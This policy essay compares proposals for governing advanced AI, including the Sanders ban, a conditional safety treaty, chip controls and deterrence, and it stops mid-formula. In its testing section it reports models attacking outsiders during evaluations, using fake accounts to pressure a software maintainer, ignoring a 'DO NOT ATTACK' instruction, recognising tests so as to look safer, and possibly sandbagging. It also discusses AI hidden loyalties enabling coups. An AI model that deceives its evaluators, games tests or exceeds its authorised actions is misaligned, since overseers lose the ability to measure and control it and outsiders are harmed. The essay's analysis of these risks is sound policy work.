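The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI. The pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. According to Stan, companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

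In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who break its rules and a "corporate death penalty" for companies that do. They compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Under the bill, the United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent anyone else from building superintelligence.

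Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, who said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", a weaker position than supporting a permanent ban.

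The definition changed between the first announcement and the bill. The summary from 3 September covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right, the ban might have covered a product already on sale. The bill introduced on 23 September covers only systems that exceed human performance in most domains or tasks.

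The summary also proposes that the new agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. But an AI that met the other half of the definition, by being able to disempower humanity, could presumably resist being switched off, so the ban is useful only if it stops developers before they build one.

### Why a ban needs a stand-in

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, objects that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. But the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had put one there. Governments knew what a nuclear weapon was, however, whereas nobody knows exactly what the first superintelligence will look like or how a developer would build it.

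Inspectors can't observe superintelligence until somebody has built it, so a ban has to rely on an earlier, measurable sign that reliably accompanies it. But each candidate sign misses some dangerous systems and includes some harmless ones.

Compute is the easiest to measure in advance, but a low cap covers many everyday models, and better algorithms let developers build more capable models without exceeding it. The wording of a cap can also leave gaps. Miotti's treaty counts only 32-bit operations, meaning calculations on numbers stored with 32 binary digits. Developers now do most of their training with 16 or fewer, so the cap, read literally, would exclude most of a frontier training run.

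Breadth of skill is closer to what people mean by superintelligence, but measuring it requires a list of tasks and a human standard. Suppose regulators choose 100 tasks, and a model beats the average adult at 80 of them and the best specialist at 20. It would count as superintelligent if the standard were the average adult, but not if it were the best specialist. Another model that beat every specialist, but only at hacking, persuasion and AI research, would be legal under either standard even though it would probably be far more dangerous.

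Superintelligence could also be defined by autonomy. US Senate bill S. 2938, as summarised by Congress Docket, defines it partly by long-term autonomous operation and partly by superhuman cognitive performance. A definition based on autonomy alone would cover software that runs a warehouse for months without help, but not a system that only answers questions, even if generals and presidents followed all its advice.

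The Sanders bill also lists "precursor characteristics", which include a system's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with these characteristics, but Stan calls self-modification a warning sign to watch for. The difference is important because a ban on systems that can deceive humans could cover a chatbot that can bluff at poker.

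Combining the measures has limited benefits. Banning systems that meet any one of them would cover more harmless systems, while banning only those that meet all of them would miss more dangerous ones. Miotti's pairing of a compute cap with a ban on superintelligence itself seems the most workable, because inspectors can enforce the cap and the broader ban gives governments grounds to act against a smaller system that looks dangerous. Companies would still be somewhat unsure what was legal.

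*Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, an account of a debate, describes a proposal by Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute. Regulators could require developers to show that a system won't cause particular harms, without defining superintelligence. This would be easier to write into law, but it serves a different objective, because a system that passed would be legal whether or not the public wanted it.

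### The benefits given up

ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called the Sanders bill a profound mistake because more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Supporters of a ban reply that narrower AI can provide much of this. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. The benefits lost under a ban therefore depend on how much more superintelligence could do than weaker systems.

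The harm from a ban also depends on how long it lasts. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year without it would mean six million deaths that could have been prevented. Delay could still be worthwhile, because reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, enough to justify about 13 years of waiting but not a permanent ban. Someone who wants a permanent ban has to believe that superintelligence can never be made safe enough, or that a world run by machines would be bad even if everyone in it were healthy.

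### The incentive to cheat

A permanent ban gives governments less reason to be patient than a temporary one. Suppose a government values life under a ban at 1, life with a working superintelligence at 2 and extinction at 0, and thinks that building superintelligence now carries a 30% risk of extinction. Building now is then worth 1.4 in expectation, compared with 1 for a permanent ban.

- If the ban is permanent, cheating is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and complying is worth 1, so the government cheats.
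- If the ban has a two-thirds chance of ending once the risk is down to 5%, complying is worth ⅔ × 0.95 × 2 + ⅓ × 1 = 1.6, so the government waits.

These numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out what would be lost by waiting and the punishment for getting caught. But some leaders do see superintelligence as a prize. In September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reported. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* warns that a ban would leave its development to outlaws, and argues that the best defence against a bad superintelligence is a good one, though that defence works only if somebody knows how to build a good one first.

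Supporters of a ban usually reply that governments can make cheating difficult and costly. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as precedents for verification. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a poor precedent because it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. Large AI data centres are easier to find than germ laboratories. Miotti notes that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates, but also warns that within a few years building superintelligence might take too few resources for anyone to monitor it.

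Sanders compares a deal with China to the nuclear diplomacy of Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1987 they signed a treaty of unlimited duration that eliminated a whole class of missiles. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. Thirty-two years would be a long time to hold back superintelligence. While it lasts, a permanent ban also gives governments less reason to stockpile chips than a ban with a set end date would.

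## Keeping measured risk acceptable: the Conditional AI Safety Treaty and red lines

Governments could also let AI development continue and stop only the models that turn out to be too dangerous. The objective is to keep the risk from loss of control, misuse and ordinary malfunctions at an acceptable level. Most developers could carry on, so this approach would restrict them much less than a low training cap or a permanent ban, but it works only if someone can measure the danger.

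The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit group, proposed a treaty of this kind, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in *Time* magazine in 2024, and Scholefield and colleagues worked out its terms the following year. A related idea is the red line, a prohibition on some use or behaviour of AI that governments consider too dangerous under any circumstances.

### How the treaty would work

The treaty has a compute threshold, but crossing it triggers oversight rather than a prohibition. Scholefield and colleagues don't choose a figure. They would leave that to AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in Britain, the United States, Japan and several other places. Developers above the threshold would face three kinds of audit:

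- **Models.** An institute or another public body looks for dangerous abilities at intervals during development. Its staff can examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers.
- **Security.** An accredited private firm checks whether thieves could steal the weights, code or training data.
- **Governance.** An accredited private firm checks the developer's emergency plans and whether its employees take safety seriously. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar at nuclear plants by reading documents and interviewing staff.

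The institutes would have to be convinced that the model poses no unacceptable risk. If they decided that the risk was unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that development stopped. The rules would ideally also cover military models, and the United States and China would have to join. Scholefield and colleagues make no exemption for an international laboratory, whereas several other proposals let such a laboratory build models that are forbidden to everyone else.

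Here is how this might go for one imagined model. The treaty leaves the procedure open, so the dates and scores are invented.

1. In January, a company tells its national institute that it plans a training run above the threshold. The cloud provider that rents it the chips separately reports how much compute it uses, which makes the run hard to hide.
2. Private auditors find that too many employees can copy the weights. The company fixes this and starts training in March.
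3. The institute tests the unfinished model after each quarter of the run. At the first test, the model can't copy itself to an outside server. At the second, it succeeds in 6 of 50 attempts.
4. The company submits a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is below the agreed level. It says its monitoring software would catch any copying. The institute's staff get a copy past the software within a week and reject the argument.
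5. The government orders the company to stop training. Other governments watch the data centre's power use and can ask for an inspection.
6. The company improves its monitoring. In September the institute can no longer get a copy past it, and training resumes.

### Why the limit needs no separate exit test

In this example, the test that stopped the model also shows when it can continue. With a training cap, however, somebody such as an expert council has to decide when the cap is no longer needed, because compute is only indirect evidence of danger.

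The advantage disappears if the institute measures ability alone. Later models will probably be able to do whatever the paused one could, so a limit on ability would gradually become a ban on all new frontier models. The imagined model could still copy itself in September, but the company would notice. The danger also depends on conditions outside the company, since hacking ability matters less once software makers have fixed the flaws it exploits. The institutes would have to keep revising their tests to reflect this, and governments could argue over each revision much as they would over lifting a cap.

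### Which red lines to draw

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in September 2025, distinguishes red lines on uses from red lines on behaviours. A ban on armies letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, for example, is a red line on use, and governments can adopt it without stopping any model's development. The conditional treaty needs red lines on what models can do, and some of these are much easier to define than others.

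Self-replication is one of the easier red lines to set. Britain's AI Security Institute has a set of tests for it called RepliBench, and developers would probably lose little revenue by respecting the line, because few customers need a model that can copy itself onto other people's computers. However, the ability has several parts, such as renting a server, copying the weights and paying the bills, and a model may be able to do some before others. The line would also do little to prevent misuse, because a model that can't replicate itself could still help someone make a pathogen.

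Cyberattack skill is a matter of degree, and defenders use the same skill to find flaws before criminals do. A red line would therefore need to specify a level of skill, such as completing a realistic simulated attack from start to finish. In spring 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to do this in one of its multi-step simulations, so two models would already have crossed that line. Models might soon cross a higher line too, since AISI finds that the length of the cyber tasks they can complete unaided has been doubling every few months.

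### What came of the Global Call

The Global Call asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*, a news report on the launch, counted more than 200 prominent signatories and said the lines might, for example, forbid AI from replicating itself or impersonating a human. More than 300 people have now signed, including 15 Nobel Prize or Turing Award winners and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The organisers endorsed no particular red line, which presumably made the appeal easier to sign but left the hardest decisions to governments.

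By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the campaign wanted. They came closest on 22 September, when leaders and ministers from 21 countries joined the European Commission in calling for mandatory testing before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that they also asked UN members to consider a new body that would verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. This proposal resembles the conditional treaty, but the thresholds don't exist yet, and convening states is much weaker than ordering a pause. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the call.

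The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* reports that participants at a 2026 meeting in Geneva were still pressing for agreed red lines. In late November, the UN's secretary-general urged countries to establish safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Even safeguards that met his deadline could arrive almost a year after the Global Call's.

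### Whether tests can measure the danger

Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that testing AI is an immature science. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's score, and nobody can think of every way a model might cause harm. They cite AISI's warning that its tests can't certify a model as safe.

A high score can also mislead, because a model that answers biology questions correctly can't necessarily help a novice make a weapon. Luca Righetti, a researcher they cite, suggests a randomised trial in which some non-experts get the model's help and others don't. That would be much more convincing than a quiz, but slower and more expensive.

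Measured ability also depends on how testers run the test. AISI found that letting models use more compute during a test changed which tasks they could solve, so an institute with a small budget could miss a dangerous skill. Cheating can also make a model look more skilled than it is, and AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

A harder problem is that models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. The best recent evidence comes from an AISI test that went wrong in July 2026. The institute had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Mythos 5 instead attempted a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people install. It submitted the code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the attempt failed. Anthropic's *An alignment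 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published by AISI in October, gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges with safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. It recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rates were much lower for Anthropic's later models, at 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

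This looks like progress, but the later Anthropic models also suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognizing the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

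For example, suppose a treaty allows a model to attack outsiders in up to 5% of tasks. Suppose also that a model would do so in 20% of real tasks, but never does when it recognises a test.

- If the model recognises no tests, the institute measures 20% and stops it.
- If it recognises 90% of tests, the institute measures 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% and lets it continue.

The model is equally dangerous in both cases.

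Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its results were fabricated, and it might be more careful with real people. But Mythos 5 described its real target as simulated during the July incident and attacked anyway, often giving reasons that the evidence didn't support. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real.

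Asking a model what it would do can't replace observing what it does. The researchers replayed the July incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When asked, Mythos 5 increasingly agreed that an attack would harm someone, but it still attacked every time. It attacked in 3 of 25 runs even after the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK".

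These results concern how models behave. A red line on ability is less vulnerable, because a model that recognises a test and behaves well may still reveal its abilities. To hide an ability, it would have to underperform deliberately, and an institute with access to the weights could try to draw the ability out by fine-tuning. Institutes would therefore do better to base pauses on ability and give little weight to good behaviour in tests, although they would then stop some models that would never have misbehaved.

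Even if a model isn't deceptive, it takes many tests to show that it rarely fails. If it behaves well in 300 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

Much therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the institutes must prove that a model is dangerous, one that can tell when it is being tested will probably get through. Miotti has argued that developers should have to prove safety instead, in which case the same uncertainty would keep the model on hold. Scholefield and colleagues lean towards this stricter rule by requiring the institutes to be convinced that a model is safe. Applied literally in 2026, that rule might stop every frontier model, turning the conditional treaty into the general halt it was meant to avoid.

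### Who decides what is acceptable

Scientists can estimate a risk, but deciding how much to accept is a political choice. Scholefield and colleagues point to the American nuclear regulator's goal that a reactor's core be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation. A 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of human extinction from AI would amount to 800,000 expected deaths a year. If 30 models each carried that risk independently, the chance of extinction within ten years would be about 3%.

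Governments that fear different harms may disagree about which models to pause, just as they may disagree about when to lift a cap. A government worried only about loss of control, for example, would not pause a model that obeys its users perfectly but gives novices real help with pathogens. The treaty could set a separate limit for each harm and require a pause for any model that exceeds one of them. Governments wouldn't have to agree on which harm is worst, but each would have to accept pauses over dangers it considers minor.

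The Existential Risk Observatory says it designed the treaty mainly to prevent loss of control and left out the geopolitical risks of an obedient superintelligence. So a model could pass every audit even if it would give one country permanent military supremacy.

The treaty also lacks a rule for disagreements between institutes. For security reasons, an institute may be able to examine only its own country's models closely, so China, for example, would have to trust an American institute's approval of an American model, and vice versa. China has no single official institute, although five organisations there do similar work. If one institute's approval were enough, a government could pressure its own institute to approve a national champion's model. Letting any institute order a pause would instead allow a government to hold back a competitor. The existing network of institutes, which met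 in Seoul in July 2026, works on good testing practice but can't stop a training run.

### Whether a pause would come too late

The July incident happened during the kind of test meant to give warning. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the problem within about an hour. But the agents had been active since 25 July, according to a passage from AISI's technical paper quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blames a lack of monitoring for this and similar incidents at AI companies.

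Other warning signs have taken much longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a Claude model that broke into a real outside system in January 2026. The company discovered this only in August, having missed it in an earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts.

Institutes could allow for delay by setting the trigger below the level they consider dangerous. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months, and four months pass between a model's last clean test and an effective pause, the trigger has to be at half the dangerous level. With a delay of seven months, it has to be below a third. A lower trigger stops more harmless models, so a very cautious version of the treaty would again start to resemble a low training cap.

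A pause also leaves the dangerous model in existence. The treaty would stop its development, but it has no rule about deleting or securing the weights, which someone could still steal. Other developers would be close behind. AISI found that two recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier.

A pause a few weeks late could still prevent most of the harm from a model that is somewhat too helpful to hackers. But a late pause would be useless against a model that had already copied itself beyond anyone's reach, which is the kind of danger the treaty's designers most wanted to prevent.

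## Preventing misuse: limiting the spread of chips and dangerous models

The treaties described so far mostly regulate training, so they do little to stop people from misusing models that already exist. A pause stops developers from improving their models, but a criminal who wants to hack a hospital only needs a copy of an existing model, or access to one. An agreement to prevent misuse has to control who gets chips, who gets model weights, and who can use the models that companies run on their own servers.

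A model can also become more dangerous without a new pre-training run. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that is very good at hacking. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model has the same pre-trained base as GLM-5.2, released in June, and Z.ai said every gain came from post-training. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. A ban on new pre-training runs would not have prevented GLM-5.3, though the limit on further training of old models in MIRI's draft agreement might have. That draft would still leave existing models in use.

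### The Secure Chips Agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, a Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI chips. The nuclear treaty forbids its members to export nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to states without international safeguards. Belfield would apply a similar rule to the most advanced AI chips. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards and check whether each country met them. Only countries that did could import these chips in large quantities. Members could resume sales to a country that later came into compliance.

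Members would have three duties:

- **Regulate developers at home.** Companies would notify the government before a frontier training run, assess the risks, protect the weights from thieves and submit the model to independent tests. Regulators could eventually refuse to let them release it.
- **Track advanced chips.** A registry would record each chip's owner from the factory until somebody destroys it.
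- **Refuse to supply outsiders.** Members would not export large numbers of advanced chips to countries that the agency had not found compliant.

The registry would come first and could start with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. Random audits would follow, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for any missing chip. Manufacturers would then build controls into new chips. For example, a chip could slow down or stop unless it regularly received a signed electronic permit. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the agency only after all this was in place.

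The main penalty is losing access to future chips. Belfield argues that countries can't avoid it by stockpiling, because each generation of chips is soon out of date. Few governments would have to cooperate, since the key suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The controls would also leave most of the electronics trade unaffected, as only about one chip in 400,000 is advanced enough to need controlling.

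Limiting the spread of chips should work fairly well against a country that wants to train frontier models without any rules. It is much weaker against criminals, who need far fewer chips to run a model than a developer needs to train one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of one long simulated attack on a company network with GLM-5.2 at about $46. Inspectors would also struggle to spot such an attack inside a data centre. Nuclear inspectors can measure how highly a country has enriched its uranium, but AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out that permitted and forbidden uses of a chip are much harder to tell apart.

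The rules on security and release matter more for preventing misuse than the rules on chips. When Belfield wrote the proposal in September 2024, no company had good enough security to reliably keep cybercrime gangs from stealing its model weights. Releasing weights is a problem even without theft, because anyone who can download them can remove the safeguards that may have led a regulator to approve the model. The treaty would therefore need a separate rule for publishing weights.

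### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, without a treaty requiring it, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because of the model's skill at hacking. The model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. In independent tests described in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model did significantly better than earlier models at multi-step attacks.

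Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. By early June they had found over 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, 63 days after the first announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described safeguards that prevent ordinary users from hacking infrastructure with it. Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*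 (2026) said the company understood that the government had learned of a way around the safeguards, but that the method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

Some restrictions lasted much longer than 63 days. In October, Anthropic was still vetting security professionals before giving them versions of its best models with fewer blocks on hacking.

### How much time defenders gained

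Keeping Mythos Preview from attackers gave defenders a head start only until attackers could get a similar model elsewhere. In the Anthropic post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) think that GLM-5.3 ended this head start. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and held back its weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The head start therefore lasted about 20 weeks.

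Other measurements suggest a longer head start. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 is about as good at hacking as the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so open-weight models may not have caught up with that model until the autumn. In July, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

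The lag also depends on the tests. For general ability, *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see.

| Source of the estimate | Lag | When open weights would match Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Fasano and colleagues, direct comparison with GLM-5.3 | Just under 5 months | Late August 2026 |
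| AISI, hacking tests | 4–7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Barry, hacking index | 6–7 months | October to November 2026 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests of general ability | 8–10 months | December 2026 to February 2027 |

The best estimate seems to be that open models will take five to seven months to match Mythos Preview, though AISI warns that past lags may not predict how quickly they will match such a large jump. Restricted access kept Mythos Preview's abilities from attackers for only the first nine weeks of that period. After that, defenders depended on Fable 5's safeguards to do so.

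Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and fixing software flaws, rather than finding them. A published fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each.

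### Delaying the release of open weights

A treaty could extend the head start by making developers wait before they publish dangerous weights. If open-weight developers are six months behind the frontier and then have to wait another six, defenders get a year. Governments would still need to agree on which models are dangerous enough to hold back, so they would face the same testing problems as under the conditional treaty.

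Z.ai's two-week delay is a small precedent. Gabriel Wagner, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights before. Z.ai meant to use the time to strengthen its safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in that finding. But AISI, which has no such interest, found that safeguards hardly hindered its own tests of two earlier open-weight models.

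A required delay would work only if every country with a developer near the frontier enforced it, because anyone in the world can download weights published in one country. China would have to take part, but Belfield expects the agency's members to be American allies, with China outside. Denying China chips is not enough, since a Chinese company still built GLM-5.3 after the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips in October 2022.

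Belfield notes that the agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to chips. Offering China chips in return for limits on publishing model weights might be the most useful bargain for preventing misuse, but the United States would be selling its main rival the means to catch up. It would also need such limits at home. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

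### An unequal bargain

Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty complain that it divides the world into countries that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and countries that are not. Belfield accepts that people could say the same about the Secure Chips Agreement, and thinks big chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it.

The chip agreement is fairer in principle than the nuclear treaty, which reserves nuclear weapons for the five countries that had tested one before 1967. Any country could qualify for chips by regulating its developers. But the countries that make the chips would have most of the influence over the standards, and could reject a rival for political reasons. The American order of June 2026 cut off citizens of allied countries as well as rivals, and the letter to Anthropic did not detail the government's concern. A country that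 left the chip agreement would also lose its supply of new chips, whereas a country can withdraw from the nuclear treaty and keep its power stations.

Chips for Peace, a similar proposal published by LawAI, proposes that members share the benefits of safe frontier AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. This would make joining more attractive, though a country using a model it doesn't own would still depend on the owner.

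### What open research would lose

With open weights, a hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone. Researchers can study the model's inner workings, as some of AISI's safety researchers do. Open models can also be very cheap. On hacking tasks that both could solve reliably, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model of similar ability.

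Low prices help defenders as well as attackers. The Next Web reports that the company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

Delaying the open release of the most dangerous models would preserve most of these benefits. Everyone could keep using older open models, and governments could let approved researchers study the new weights in secure facilities. The delay would most harm small organisations that need the newest model to defend themselves and can't afford a closed one.

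### Smuggled chips

MIRI estimates that smugglers have brought at least 100,000 H100s into China, which suggests that chip smuggling is a bigger problem than Belfield, who considers it relatively insignificant, allows. The proposed remedy is to verify where chips are. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Smugglers can't make a chip seem closer than it is, because they can only delay the reply.

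The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for an American law requiring location checks, says that Nvidia agrees it can add them through software and that prototypes already work. But a smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could have another computer reply from where the chip is supposed to be. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* criticizes the draft rules for not specifying what happens if someone breaks the secure hardware or fakes the signal, and says strict controls could make foreign buyers trust American technology less. Location checks would probably make it much harder to hide a large training cluster, but they would do little to stop someone from running a downloaded model on a few chips.

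### How much models help attackers

These restrictions are worth little if AI gives attackers little practical help. Open models have sometimes done badly in hacking tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a test of Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, by American and British government institutes. In 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20 with their safeguards off.

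*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. Lambert had pointed out that more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, there was little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of serious software flaws followed in October. Lambert still mostly defends the claim, but nervously, and is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. The wave is ambiguous evidence, because people also reveal more flaws when defenders are finding them.

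The Firefox experiment is better evidence that open models make some attacks cheap, although an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. This evidence seems strong enough to justify having developers wait some months before publishing the weights of the best hacking models. It is a weaker argument for denying chips to whole countries, which would harm those countries much more than a delay would and do less to stop criminals.

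A few months' delay would help less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. Software companies can often fix a flaw within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine may take months or years. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, a treaty would have to hold it back for much longer, even if open-weight developers were just as far behind the leading companies.

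## Preventing domination and war: deterrence and shared control of AI

Keeping chips and model weights away from criminals leaves a few companies and governments in control of the technology. People who fear domination worry about those companies and governments. They want an agreement that prevents anyone from using AI to take lasting power over everyone else, and that keeps rivals from going to war because each fears the other will take such power.

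### Who could take control

Within a country, a small group could use AI to seize power. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and coups fail if enough of them refuse. In 2025 Tom Davidson and two colleagues at the research organisation Forethought described how AI could remove this obstacle. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the president. The head of an AI company could secretly build a personal loyalty into models that the army later buys. A few insiders could also keep the most capable model to themselves and have it plan the coup. Davidson and his colleagues want companies to train models to refuse to help with coups and to let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties.

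A company could also become too powerful for the public to control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed this risk in a long essay published on 26 January 2026. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommends the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. AI companies own large data centres, know best how to use their models, and could feed propaganda to tens or hundreds of millions of users. Amodei suggests that they publicly promise not to feed users propaganda, stockpile weapons, or let individuals use large amounts of compute without oversight. He considers companies a lesser threat than governments because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, though he has an obvious interest in that ranking.

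One state could also gain a decisive advantage over all the others. Amodei worries most about China's government, because it combines advanced AI with autocracy and mass surveillance. A small lead might be enough, because each generation of AI can help build the next, so the leader may pull further ahead.

Treaties are better suited to managing rivalry between states than to preventing coups, because a ruler who planned to use AI against the population would be unlikely to allow foreign inspections. Amodei also points out that several equally matched powers could each repress their own people, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. An agreement could therefore prevent any one country from dominating the world and still leave most people living under dictators.

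### Why a lead could start a war

A government that expects a rival to become unbeatable has a reason to attack while it still can. Its own nuclear weapons might not reassure it. Amodei fears that powerful AI could find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches.

Suppose country B values the present balance of power at 1 and domination by country A at 0. Bombing A's data centres is worth 0.7 to B, because it would probably preserve the balance but might start a major war. If A has a probability *p* of becoming dominant, waiting is worth 1 − *p*.

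- If B puts *p* at 20%, waiting is worth 0.8, so B waits.
- If B puts *p* at 40%, waiting is worth 0.6, so B attacks.

B acts on its own estimate of the chance that A's project will succeed, so it could attack A over a project that was never going to succeed. A limit that B can verify could prevent the war by lowering that estimate.

Nuclear rivals have a reason to wait that AI rivals may lack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) works out how valuable a first nuclear strike has to be before it is worth launching:

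*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

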